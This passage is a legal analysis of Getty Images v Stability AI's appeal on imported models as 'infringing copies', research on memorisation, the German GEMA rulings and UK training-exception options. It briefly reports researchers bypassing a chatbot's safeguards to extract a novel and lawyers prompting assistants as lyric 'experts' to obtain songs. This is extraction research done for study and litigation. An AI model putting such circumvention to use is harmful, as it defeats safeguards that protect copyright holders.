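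The judge also had to decide how to record the claims that Getty had dropped. Getty wanted the order to call them discontinued. According to the law firm CMS, Getty argued that Stability might otherwise use the order against it abroad, including in the American case. The judge dismissed the claims because Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions "at vast expense", but she required the order to say that Getty had then abandoned them.

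Getty must pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, starting with almost £4.4 million. A successful appeal would presumably reopen that order, so Getty has both a legal and a financial reason to continue.

The judge said the appeal raised a pure question of law. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubts this because the judge's ruling also rests on complicated findings of fact and on Getty's concessions.

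### The arguments

The Court of Appeal heard the case in the week of 9 November 2026 and may give judgment by early 2027. According to Pinsent Masons, Getty wants the court to find Stability liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK. Popple and Acton list Getty's written grounds, which amount to three complaints about the trial judge's reasoning.

The first is that she disregarded a clear definition. Section 27(1) says that "infringing copy" is to be interpreted in accordance with that section, which defines the term by how an article was made. It does not state that the article must be a copy. Getty says the judge took that requirement from the meaning of "copy" in section 17.

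Parts of the Act support each side. Section 17 says that its account of copying and copies applies throughout the copyright part of the Act, which includes section 27, so the judge had good reason to consult it. Sections 22 and 23 also refer to an infringing copy "of the work". On Getty's reading, a single file of weights would be an infringing copy of every unlicensed photograph used to train it, possibly millions of them, which is an odd use of the phrase. But a statutory definition can give a phrase an odd meaning, and Parliament chose the words "article" and "making" in this definition.

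Getty's second complaint concerns the judge's interpretation of "making". She treated the making of the model as the production of the final file, and held that the training beforehand was irrelevant. Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), an article by a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys, argues that this was probably her main error. It gives the analogy of making a cake, which includes choosing and mixing the ingredients as well as taking the sponge out of the oven, even though nobody can get the ingredients back out afterwards.

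The comparison works for the word "making" but doesn't address the word "copy". Using copies to train a model does not by itself make the model a copy. Getty has to persuade the court both that making a model includes training it and that something can be an "infringing copy" without ever having been a copy.

Another of Carpmaels & Ransford's arguments relies on the word "also" in section 27(3), which covers imported articles. The firm reads the subsection as an equal and alternative definition that doesn't depend on what the article contains. That puts too much weight on one word. Sections 27(2) and 27(3) both depend on the article's "making", and "also" seems only to add imports to the articles that 27(2) already covers.

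Getty's third complaint is that the judge's reasoning was circular and ignored the purpose of the Act. She said that section 27 is not concerned with a process that ends in an article "which is not itself an infringing copy", which Getty says assumes the answer. This is probably Getty's best criticism of the judgment as written, but the Court of Appeal could accept it and still reach the same result through the ordinary meaning of "copy".

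Stability answers that any widening of liability is a matter for Parliament. It can cite a passage that the High Court quoted at trial, in which Lord Wilberforce wrote that courts should be "much less willing" to extend an Act to subject matter different "in kind or dimension" from what it was passed for. Stability can argue that a pirated file in the cloud is the same kind of thing as one on a floppy disk, whereas a set of weights containing no photographs is something new. Getty can reply that it is asking the court only to apply the words of section 27(3) as they stand, not to extend them.

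The argument for leaving the question to Parliament is awkward in practice, because the government is waiting for the courts. If the judges also wait, nobody will have decided whether the present rule is sensible. That is a reason for ministers to act, but it doesn't help a court interpret a 1988 statute.

The BPI, the record labels' trade body, intervened in the appeal over offshore training. An intervener is not a party to the case but has the court's permission to make submissions. The result matters to music companies because it would apply to models trained on recordings as much as to those trained on photographs.

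### Three examples

The parties argued over several analogies, most of them Stability's. The trial judge did not find them helpful and wrote that she would keep to the facts of Stable Diffusion. That was a reasonable way to decide one case, but the Court of Appeal's interpretation of section 27(3) will apply to every kind of article, so each reading should also be tested on other articles.

#### CDs pressed abroad

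Suppose a factory abroad presses CDs of a British band's album without a licence, and a dealer ships them to London. Pressing a disc copies the recording onto it. Doing this in the UK would have infringed copyright, so the imported discs are infringing copies under section 27(3).

Carpmaels & Ransford use counterfeit DVDs to show that the section stops people from avoiding UK copyright by manufacturing elsewhere. They are right about its purpose. But the section covers counterfeit DVDs on both readings, because making each disc involves copying and each disc contains a copy, so the example can't show whether Parliament meant to cover articles that contain no copy.

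#### A memory chip that briefly held a game

Stability's reading easily accounts for *Sony v Ball*, in which Mr Justice Laddie treated a memory chip as an infringing copy only while it held data from a game.

Getty's reading is harder to reconcile with Laddie's decision. The factory that manufactured the chip copied no game, so if "making" meant the whole process of manufacture, as in the cake example, the chip would never have been an infringing copy. Laddie's result requires "making" to refer to the moment the data arrived, which is close to the narrow meaning the trial judge preferred.

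Getty answers that Stability copied the photographs while making the model. That explains why a model might be an infringing copy from the start, if it can be one at all, but not why an article that never contained the work should count as a copy of it.

Laddie's judgment in *Sony v Ball* isn't entirely consistent. He said that the chip was an infringing article only "for a short time", but also that it doesn't matter whether the article "remains in that state". Read literally, the second statement means a chip could still be an infringing copy after somebody had wiped it. The trial judge followed the first statement, which gives the more sensible result. *Sony v Ball* is a High Court decision, so the Court of Appeal is free to depart from it.

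#### Weights that never held an image

The two readings give opposite answers about Stable Diffusion. The trial judge chose between them partly by distinguishing the creation of the weights from the production of a record of them. That distinction is less clear for software than she suggested, because the training program overwrites the stored weights after every batch of pictures, creating and recording the new ones together. Getty could fairly argue that the final file is just the last of these recordings and that the judge had no reason to single it out. But on the facts Getty accepted, none of the earlier versions contained a photograph either.

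Stability's reading accounts for all three examples with a single rule. Getty's reading fits the wording of section 27(3) at least as well for the weights, and it does more to stop developers avoiding UK law. The High Court's result still looks more likely than not to survive appeal, though not by a wide margin. Popple and Acton think the point is arguable either way and describe the Court of Appeal as "quite IP-owner friendly".

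### Would ordinary software be an infringing copy too?

Getty's reading calls for caution partly because it is hard to confine to AI. Popple and Acton warn that it could cover any article produced with the benefit of an infringing work at any stage, subject to the knowledge requirement.

For example, a studio abroad might design a game with an unlicensed copy of a drawing program. Running the program copies it into the computer's memory, which would infringe copyright if it happened in the UK. If an article is an infringing copy whenever making it involved unlicensed copying, the game is an infringing copy of the drawing program, even though it contains none of the program's code. A British shop that knew about the piracy would then infringe by selling the game. The same reasoning would apply to a chair designed with the program, since furniture is certainly an "article".

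Getty could reply that photographs contribute more to a model than a drawing program does to a game. At trial it stressed that repeated exposure to the training data "fundamentally alters" the weights. A court might use this argument to require that the copied work shape the content of the article and not merely serve as a tool. That limit would exclude the chair but still cover a spellchecker tuned on unlicensed newspaper articles.

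But section 27(3) contains no such limit. Getty's main complaint is that the judge added a requirement that isn't in the section, and Getty would be asking the Court of Appeal to add a different one.

The knowledge requirement offers some protection, since a shop that has no reason to suspect piracy doesn't infringe by selling a pirated game. But a letter from the copyright owner could change that, at least if it gave convincing details. Getty sent Stability a letter of claim in January 2023, and the High Court mentioned it in its findings on knowledge. Owners of widely copied works could send similar letters to British companies that use a popular model.

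### If Getty wins

A win for Getty on appeal would not end the case, because the trial judge did not decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed copyright. The Court of Appeal might decide that question itself or send it back to the High Court. The losing side could also ask for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court.

However, Getty would already have the trial judge's fallback findings on importation, distribution and knowledge. The High Court made a small error in placing the distribution under section 23(d), which covers distribution "otherwise than in the course of a business", when the finding fits section 23(c).

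Getty also wouldn't have to trace every photograph to establish liability. Stability had said it would not dispute that 17 sample works were used to train various versions of the model. Getty later dropped four of them, but the other 13 could be enough to show infringement. Working out damages for a much larger part of the collection would be harder.

The consequences for other companies would depend on how their models reach people in the UK:

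| How people in the UK use a model trained abroad | If Getty wins | If Getty loses |
|---|---|---|
| They download the weights | Distributors and business users may be liable if they have the required knowledge | No secondary infringement unless the weights have contained copies |
| They use a remote service on servers abroad | No secondary infringement | No secondary infringement |
| They use a remote service on servers in the UK | The company running the servers may be liable, because it holds the weights in the UK | No secondary infringement unless the weights have contained copies |

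The first row would affect companies that release their weights for anyone to download. CMS expect rights holders could seek damages and court orders against distribution in the UK. Fairhurst notes that businesses might also be barred from possessing, selling, hiring out or advertising such models. A hobbyist who downloads a model for private and domestic use would not infringe by importing it, but the company that supplied the file still might.

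Under the second row, developers could easily avoid infringement by providing the model through a website instead of offering downloads in the UK. Popple and Acton call this a "work-around" and wonder whether Getty could argue that the web version infringes too. Getty's concession about DreamStudio at trial makes that difficult.

The trial judge did not discuss servers in the UK, so the third row is an inference. Her finding about DreamStudio depended on the servers being abroad. A company that moved the same weights to a data centre near London would bring them into the country and possess them there in the course of business. If Getty wins, developers would have a reason to keep their models out of British data centres.

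This limits how much Getty's victory helps rights holders. It would mainly affect open models and the British start-ups that build on them. The largest AI companies could carry on, because they mostly sell access to models on their own servers. Record labels might gain less than photographers, because people use a music generator such as Suno through a website or an app and so have no weights to import.

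A ban may not hurt Stability much, because it has already retired the older versions that infringed Getty's trade marks. Damages for past downloads could matter more. Getty would benefit more from stronger bargaining power, since a developer that wants to offer downloads in the UK would have a reason to buy a licence first.

### If Getty loses

If the High Court's ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad on unlicensed works and offer it in the UK, as long as the weights have never contained copies. A rights holder could still sue over a model that has memorised a work, or over infringing pictures that a model generates in the UK. The University of London's conclusion that AI companies can train abroad and "UK copyright law will not reach them" is therefore right about the training but too broad as a description of the law.

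The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks the ruling could discourage companies from training in the UK, where they risk claims for primary infringement. Getty's reading would reduce the disadvantage of training in the UK but not remove it, because competitors could still train abroad and offer a remote service. It would also affect models trained in the UK, because section 27(2) uses the word "making" too. A model trained there on unlicensed works could become an infringing copy, and companies that dealt in it could be liable along with the developer.

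Getty could also lose on a different ground. Stability can argue again, without needing permission, that an "article" has to be a physical object, because the winner of a case can use a respondent's notice to defend the result for other reasons. Popple and Acton think it quite possible that the Court of Appeal would agree, particularly if the judges are willing to read what ministers told Parliament in the 1980s. This would be worse for rights holders than a loss on the other ground, because they would also lose the trial judge's ruling that secondary infringement extends to digital files.

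If secondary infringement did not cover intangible copies, copyright owners would lose less protection against pirated e-books than against models. Anyone who downloads a pirated e-book in the UK makes a copy of it there, so the owner can often sue for primary infringement instead. But downloading weights that contain no photographs doesn't copy a photograph. Popple and Acton suggest that the court may decide that Parliament meant primary infringement to deal with intangible copies. That is plausible for e-books, but it would leave Getty with no copyright claim over the model.

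If Getty loses, rights holders could instead ask a court to judge foreign training under foreign law. A Munich court did this when GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance, the court first held that German law on collecting societies allowed GEMA to bring its claim there, then explained American fair use to German readers over 30 pages. It found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain songs and had infringed copyright in the United States by copying them for training.

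English courts can sometimes hear claims under foreign copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth*, a 2011 dispute about Star Wars stormtrooper helmets, the Supreme Court held that they can hear a claim under American copyright law if they have jurisdiction over the defendant. Stability is an English company, so Getty might have been able to bring such a claim in London. Getty instead sued under UK law and then lacked evidence of copying in the UK, so The Freelance is wrong to say that its case failed partly on jurisdiction.

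Suing in England under foreign copyright law avoids the argument about section 27(3), and it doesn't matter whether people download the model or use it through a website. But the foreign law may favour the developer. A claimant who sued in London over training in California would still have to defeat a fair use defence, and could usually do that more conveniently in California.

### Changing the law on imported models

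Parliament could settle the question by amending section 27. The simplest amendment would say that making an AI model includes training it, and that the model need not contain a copy of the work to be an infringing copy. If limited to AI, this would make Getty's reading law without affecting chairs and ordinary games. Parliament could instead confirm the High Court's reading.

An amendment reflecting Getty's position would leave enforcement to rights holders. Each would have to find out that a developer had used their works, prove that the defendant had the required knowledge, and pay for a lawsuit. Without a further change to the law, the amendment would also not cover remote services on foreign servers.

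Many rights holders would therefore prefer compliance with UK copyright rules to be a condition of access to the UK market, as the all-party parliamentary group on music proposed in 2024. In January 2025, the House of Lords voted for an early version of Baroness Kidron's amendments to the data bill. That version would have applied UK copyright law to operators of AI models and web crawlers with links to the UK, wherever the copying took place.

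A market condition has two advantages over an amendment to section 27. It can cover remote services, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a copyright owner to sue. But Parliament would have to choose the regulator and decide what to do about models already trained on unlicensed works, since a fine would leave them on sale and a ban would take them away from everyone who uses them.

#### The EU's approach

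The EU's AI Act contains the best-known rule of this type. Under Article 53, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and must publish a summary of its training data. Recital 106, in the Act's introductory text, says the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the developer did the copying. The stated aim is to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Offering remote access to a model can count as placing it on the market, so the rule can apply even if nobody downloads the model.

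The EU AI Act's recital on training abroad helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't create duties of its own, and Article 53 doesn't mention training abroad. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which is territorial like the UK's. A developer can argue that copying pictures in California breaks no EU copyright rule, so the policy need not cover it. Even if that argument fails, the Act doesn't turn the foreign copying into copyright infringement. The European Commission can fine the developer, but a photographer gets no new right to sue for damages.

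Critics of such rules, including OpenAI, object that the rules extend one country's law to another's territory. The simplest form of this objection goes too far, because countries routinely set conditions for selling things in their own markets.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the cost of training. A carmaker can fit different headlights for different countries, but a developer can't easily remove one country's photographs from a finished model. If Japan permits training on a picture and the UK requires a licence, a company selling in both countries has to follow the British rule everywhere, train a second model or leave the UK. If several countries had such rules, the strictest would tend to govern training worldwide.

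Developers are more likely to accept that cost for the EU than for the UK, which is a much smaller market. A British rule like the EU's would add less to their costs than one requiring a licence for every work, since they already have to follow the EU rule to sell there. But it would give rights holders much less than they are asking for, because the EU requires developers to respect opt-outs and most British rights holders want developers to ask permission first.

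## Does an AI model contain copies of the works it was trained on?

The High Court's reasoning would still allow a claim over a model that has contained a copy of somebody's work. Getty never alleged this about Stable Diffusion, but another rights holder might be able to prove it.

Proof that a model's weights contain a photograph would also allow a simpler claim, for primary infringement, because anyone who downloaded those weights in the UK would be copying the photograph there.

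### What it means to memorise a work

A model's weights file stores its numerical parameters, and nobody can open it and find a photograph or a poem. When a language model repeats a newspaper article, it rebuilds the text from those parameters one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as Rijo explains in *Explaining regurgitation* (2026).

Researchers define memorisation by what people can get back out of a model. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a piece of training data as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. On this definition, memorisation happens during training and a copied output is only evidence of it, so a model can have memorised a work that no user has ever asked for.

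This limits the value of statistics about how often models repeat their training data. Rijo mentions a disputed rate of 0.00012%, or roughly one in 830,000. A rate that low may reassure a company about ordinary use, but a novelist can't tell from it whether the model can reproduce her novel.

Lawyers disagree about whether a memorised work is legally a copy. Grimmelmann argues that it is. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will treat a memorised work as a copy only if it is easy to extract. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases, including one brought against Stability AI, but had no clients by July 2026.

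A language model gives almost every possible next word some probability, so with enough attempts and a detailed enough prompt, a person could get nearly any text out of it, including texts it was never trained on. A legal test that ignored the effort involved would treat every language model as a copy of nearly every text, which is a good reason to consider how easy extraction is. But under a test based on ease, a developer could make extraction harder by adding a filter to its website, and the model would then seem to stop being a copy even though its weights had not changed.

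### The size argument

In the Getty trial, the main evidence against storage was the size of the files. Professor Brox's figures make the full dataset about 64,000 times larger than the weights, and they also give averages for a single image:

- 220 terabytes ÷ 5.85 billion images ≈ 38 kilobytes for an average image.
- 3.44 gigabytes ÷ 5.85 billion images ≈ 0.6 bytes of weights for each image, which is less than a single letter of plain text takes up.

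Stability trained on subsets of this dataset, so the last figure is somewhat too low. Even if the model was trained on only a tenth of the images, its weights would have room for about six bytes per image, and no method can compress an ordinary photograph that far. Brox was right that the weights cannot store all of the training images. The experts on both sides agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of billions of pictures.

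Even at an average of six bytes or half a byte per image, the model could still store some images in full. A thousand average images would take up about 38 megabytes, or 1.1% of the weights file, and the whole file could hold around 91,000 if it held nothing else. The file is therefore too small to store more than a tiny fraction of the dataset's 5.85 billion images at that quality, but that fraction could still amount to thousands of images.

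Training also gives some images more space in the weights than others. A photograph that appears once in the data has little influence on the weights. One that appears a thousand times pushes them in the same direction a thousand times in each pass through the data, and eventually the model can reduce its error by reproducing that picture. According to a technical primer agreed by both sides, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some of them to memorise individual images. The primer linked this memorisation to images that are both duplicated in the data and unusual enough to share few patterns with the rest.

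The Getty watermarks probably have a similar explanation. But a model can learn to draw a watermark without memorising any of the photographs underneath, so the watermarks are poor evidence that the weights contain Getty's pictures.

Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion contains copies of the works it was trained on, or that any particular photograph had received special emphasis in training. The trial therefore established that the model can memorise pictures, but not whether it had memorised any of Getty's.

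### Recovering pictures

The best-known experiment on Stable Diffusion dates from January 2023, the month Getty sued. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data and used each caption as a prompt 500 times, generating 175 million pictures. Each attempt starts from different random noise, so a model composing something new should give varied results. The researchers therefore looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture and compared those pictures with the training images. An automated test confirmed 94 matches, and checking by eye raised the total to 109.

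Researchers recovered 109 training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, about 0.03% of those they tested. They had chosen the images that the model was most likely to have memorised, and most of the 109 had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual images and recovered none. The method could find only images that the model reproduced when given their captions, so 109 is a minimum, but the results suggest that the model had memorised very few images.

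*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, a 2025 paper by Bonnaire and colleagues, helps to explain why. They trained image generators on collections of faces of different sizes. Whatever the size, the generators needed roughly the same amount of training to make good new faces. Memorisation began later, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of training images. A developer with a huge and varied dataset can therefore stop training long before the model memorises most of it. Duplicate images weaken this protection because the model trains on them far more often.

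Other kinds of image generator may memorise more. Kowalczuk and colleagues, in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), recovered 698 training images from a model that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. That model was trained on a research collection of about 1.3 million images, far fewer than Stable Diffusion's, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial products trained on billions. Still, it shows that a court can't assume every image generator behaves like the one in Getty's case.

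### Recovering books

The evidence is stronger for text. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested 200 books on a range of language models whose weights anyone can download. They studied individual books because copyright protects individual works, whereas most earlier research had estimated an average rate of memorization across all of a model's training data.

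Researchers gave a model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact words that come next. Luck is easy to rule out when the continuation is 50 tokens long. If a model that had never seen the book gave each correct token a 50% chance, the probability of getting all 50 right would be one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. To reproduce all 50 tokens half of the time, a model must give each correct token an average chance of almost 99%.

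Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could generate nearly all of it from its opening words. In an early version of the study from 2025, the model reproduced passages covering 42% of the novel at least half the time.

The size argument does not rule out a copy in this case, because the novel takes up less than half a megabyte as plain text and the model's weights take up around 140 gigabytes. A model could hold many popular books while using only a small part of its capacity.

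Commercial chatbots have the same weakness, although their developers try to block it. Monitor's *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian reprint of an article from The Atlantic, reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale extracted long passages of books from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their paper, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), reports recovering about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. A figure may be low because the model's filter works well rather than because the model contains less of the book.

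### *GEMA v OpenAI*

On 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court in Germany found that two language models did contain copies. GEMA had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025).

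GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a song were, who had written them and how the first verse went. The chatbot answered without searching the web, which was essential because lyrics copied from a website would not be evidence of what its weights contain. For one of the two models, GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom assistants that were told they were experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. This instruction encouraged the model to answer but didn't supply any of the lyrics.

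The court compared the answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised the songs, even though the answers differed in places. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*.

The court then held that memorisation is reproduction under German copyright law. The parameters fix the lyrics in a physical form, and people can perceive them indirectly by using the chatbot. GEMA did not have to identify which parameters held which song. This is sensible, because nobody can do that yet, and requiring it would protect every developer no matter how much memorised text its model could output.

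Germany's text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI. The court thought the exception covers copies made while assembling the training data, but not reproduction during training itself, which goes beyond preparing works for analysis. OpenAI was also liable for the lyrics in the chatbot's answers, because a user does not provoke the infringement by asking a simple question.

The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case is on appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The decision covers only the nine lyrics, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Many websites carry the lyrics of famous songs like these, so a model is likely to memorise them. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about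 whether a model would memorise an obscure song that appeared only once in its training data.

### *GEMA v Suno*

On 31 July 2026 the same court applied this approach to music in LG München I (2026). The case concerned five songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its music generator on complete recordings, including these songs.

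GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "70s, Disco", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA argued that the generator could have produced the familiar tunes only if it had memorised them.

Suno objected that a song's lyrics largely dictate its rhythm and the shape of its melody, and that GEMA had made 338 attempts over several months. GEMA used 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 for "Big in Japan", but only four for "Mambo No. 5". For each song, it then submitted the recording that showed the infringement most clearly.

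This is weaker evidence than the recited lyrics in the OpenAI case. Somebody who picks the best result from 176 attempts will find some resemblance by chance. But the same words can be sung to different tunes, as many hymns are, so a close match to a long melody is hard to explain unless the model contained something of the original. Chance is a much less likely explanation for "Mambo No. 5", where there were only four attempts.

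Suno also made the size argument, saying that its parameters did not have space to store even 1% of the training data and that it saw no reason why the model would have stored these six works in particular. However, the training data contained millions of recordings, so 1% would be tens of thousands, and even a small fraction of that would leave room for six. Well-known songs are also likely to appear in the data more than once, for example as live versions and covers, which could explain why the model memorised them.

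The court agreed with GEMA that the model had memorised the works, since it reproduced them in response to what Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* calls "relatively simple prompts". Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that the court also held this memorisation to be an infringing reproduction in Germany, where copies of the model were stored on servers. The court's order prohibits Suno from storing the works there "in the form of parameters". Suno could find this hard to obey without removing the model from German servers or training a new one.

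According to The Freelance, the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. An MP3 file discards part of the recording and makes no sound until a program decodes it, but nobody doubts that it is a copy of the song. The comparison answers the objection that a model holds only numbers. It is weaker in another respect, because an MP3 file returns the same song every time, whereas a music generator's output varies and mostly consists of other songs.

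That variation matters less than it appears to, because the information in the weights stays fixed while the output changes. Both sides in the Suno case accepted that the neural networks are deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same calculation. In the part of Suno's system that works like a language model, the randomness comes from a later step that chooses among the probabilities the network produces.

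GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says the court agreed that using GEMA's repertoire requires a licence. The finding about memorisation is narrower, because it concerns six works and does not prove that the model contains everything Suno trained on. CMS reported that the judgment was not yet final.

### Do the London and Munich rulings conflict?

The two courts were dealing with very different facts:

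| | *Getty v Stability* | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the claimant say the model held its works? | No | Yes, nine lyrics | Yes, five songs and a chorus |
| What was the evidence? | None that the model had memorised Getty's works | Lyrics in answer to simple questions, without a web search | Recordings made from the lyrics, title and style |
| Where was the model? | Downloaded in the UK; Stability's own service ran abroad | Servers in Germany and elsewhere in Europe | Servers in Germany, among other places |
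| What was the claim about the model? | Secondary infringement by importing and distributing it | Reproduction in the model | Reproduction in the model |

A judge could accept all three results. The two courts ruled on different questions. The High Court decided that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy, while the Munich court decided that parameters can contain a copy and that some of them did.

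The two courts describe models differently. The High Court said that weights are purely the product of learned patterns, and developers will quote that statement. But the judge was describing Stable Diffusion on facts that Getty had accepted, and she also recorded the experts' agreement about memorisation. She had no reason to consider what the law would be if a pattern were so detailed that it amounted to the work itself.

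If a UK court heard evidence like GEMA's, the CDPA's broad definition of copying would give the claimant a good argument. A developer could reply that the weights hold instructions for making many possible outputs, and that a pianist who knows a song by heart is not a copy of it. That comparison is limited because weights, unlike a pianist, can be downloaded. The better defence would be that the particular work is too hard to recover from the weights for them to count as storing it.

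### The EU case on Gemini

The EU's Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. The Hungarian news website operator Like Company sued Google, claiming that Google had trained its Gemini chatbot on Like Company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both the training and the answers.

On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges before they decide, recommended that they not answer the questions about training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) calls these questions hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles. He still discusses them at length, but warns that some of his views are provisional. He considers that training a language model involves reproducing works, and he does not think the international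 test for copyright exceptions requires a narrower reading of the EU's text and data mining exception. He deals separately with the trained model, but his opinion won't settle whether a model is a copy, because it is provisional and he thinks the question is inadmissible.

Szpunar's firmer conclusions concern a chatbot that looks up articles on the web while answering a question. As Rijo reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), Szpunar thinks such a chatbot can infringe by giving answers that let people skip the article, or by getting past a paywall. Facts remain free for anyone to use. None of this depends on memorisation, because the chatbot takes the text from the web and not from its weights. Because a chatbot can get text this way, GEMA's lawyers had to rule out a web search.

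Szpunar's opinion does not bind the EU judges, who have yet to rule (EconoTimes, *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights*, 2026). Since Brexit, UK courts may take account of new rulings from the Court of Justice, including this one, but do not have to follow them. Rulings from before the end of 2020 carry more weight, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from those too.

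A ruling on what counts as reproduction could still be persuasive in London, because UK copyright law developed alongside the EU directive that harmonised that right. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith relied partly on a 2022 EU ruling when she decided that a file in the cloud can be an infringing copy. A ruling on press publishers' rights or the EU's data mining exception would be less useful, since the UK never adopted the 2019 directive that contains them. The Munich decisions don't bind UK courts and could persuade them only by their reasoning, and an appeal court may overturn them.

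### What a UK claimant would have to prove

A rights holder who wanted to bring a memorisation case in the UK would have to establish several things that Getty did not attempt to prove:

1. **The model reproduces a particular work.** The claimant must own the copyright or hold an exclusive licence, and must show that the output contains the whole work or a substantial part of it. Two photographs of Big Ben may look alike because they show the same building, so the match has to include choices the photographer made, such as the framing and the light.
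2. **The output comes from the weights.** The claimant should switch off web search, avoid prompts that describe the work in detail, and record every attempt, including the failures. It also needs evidence that the developer trained on the work, although a sufficiently close match may be enough for a court to infer this.
3. **Holding the work in this form is copying.** No UK court has decided this, and a developer could argue that the law should require easy extraction.
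4. **The model was in the UK.** A download or a British server would do. If the model stays on servers abroad, the claimant would have to rely on copies that appear in the outputs.

For secondary infringement, the claimant must also prove knowledge, which could be harder in a memorisation case than it was for Getty. The judge's findings were about what Stability knew of its training data, but in a memorisation case the developer would have to know, or have reason to believe, that the model itself contained the work. Stability denied this in its written defence. A letter to the developer setting out the prompts and the matching pictures would probably be enough to prove knowledge from then on, but not for earlier downloads.

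The claimant would also have to test the right version of the model, because memorisation depends on the training data and the length of training. Carlini and colleagues recovered pictures from an early Stable Diffusion model, and Getty can't hold Stability responsible for downloads of the first public versions. Proof that one of those versions had memorised a photograph would not show that a later version had.

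A rights holder who proved that a model contains a copy of a work could gain a great deal of power over the developer. No one can simply cut a single picture out of a weights file, so an order to stop distributing the copy might stop distribution of the whole model. Owners of widely republished works, such as famous news photographs and hit songs, have the best chance of obtaining such an order. A photographer whose pictures each appeared once on her own website would probably be unable to show the court a copy, even if the developer had trained on all of them.

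## Would a training exception bring AI development to the UK, and who would pay?

If the High Court's ruling stands, a UK copyright exception would make a legal difference only to developers who train in the UK. Companies that train abroad already need no UK licence, provided their models' weights have never contained copies of the works. If Getty wins its appeal, the exception could also benefit companies that train abroad, because it would change which imported models count as infringing copies.

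### What the appeal does to each option

The table shows whether a developer would need licences under UK copyright law for the works it trains on. It assumes that people in the UK download the weights and that the weights contain no copies of the works.

| Option | Training in the UK | Training abroad, if the High Court's ruling stands | Training abroad, if Getty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Yes, on the most likely reading of the law | No | Yes |
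| 1: licences required in all cases | Yes | Yes, under a new rule | Yes |
| 2: broad exception, no opt-out | Not for works it can lawfully access | No | Not for works it can lawfully access |
| 3: broad exception with opt-out | Only for works whose owners have opted out, or that it cannot lawfully access | No | Only for works whose owners have opted out, or that it cannot lawfully access |

The last column follows from section 27(3) of the CDPA. On Getty's reading, a court would have to ask whether UK law would have allowed the training if it had taken place in the UK. An exception would allow training on every work it covered, so the model would not be an infringing copy of those works.

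Under Option 3, the court would have to ask this about each work separately. Suppose a developer abroad trains on a billion pictures, and the owners of ten million of them have opted out. The model would be an infringing copy of those ten million pictures but not of the rest. A court order protecting the ten million could stop UK downloads of the whole model, as could an order protecting a memorised picture. A foreign developer that wanted to offer downloads in the UK would have a reason to respect British opt-outs wherever it trained.

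The UK government wrote in March 2026 that an exception with an opt-out would "not affect secondary infringement". The exception would not permit anyone to import infringing copies, but it would affect which articles are infringing copies if Getty is right about section 27(3). The government was relying on the High Court's view that a model must contain a copy of the work to be an infringing copy. The government also assumed in its impact assessment that Option 3 would place no new copyright requirements on models trained abroad, which might not hold in practice if Getty won.

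Parliament could avoid some of this uncertainty by stating whether a new exception covers models trained before it came into force. Otherwise, a court might apply the law as it stood at the time of training. Parliament would also have to address later sales, because the existing research exception treats a copy as infringing if somebody sells it. A similar clause in a new exception could start another argument about whether a model is a copy.

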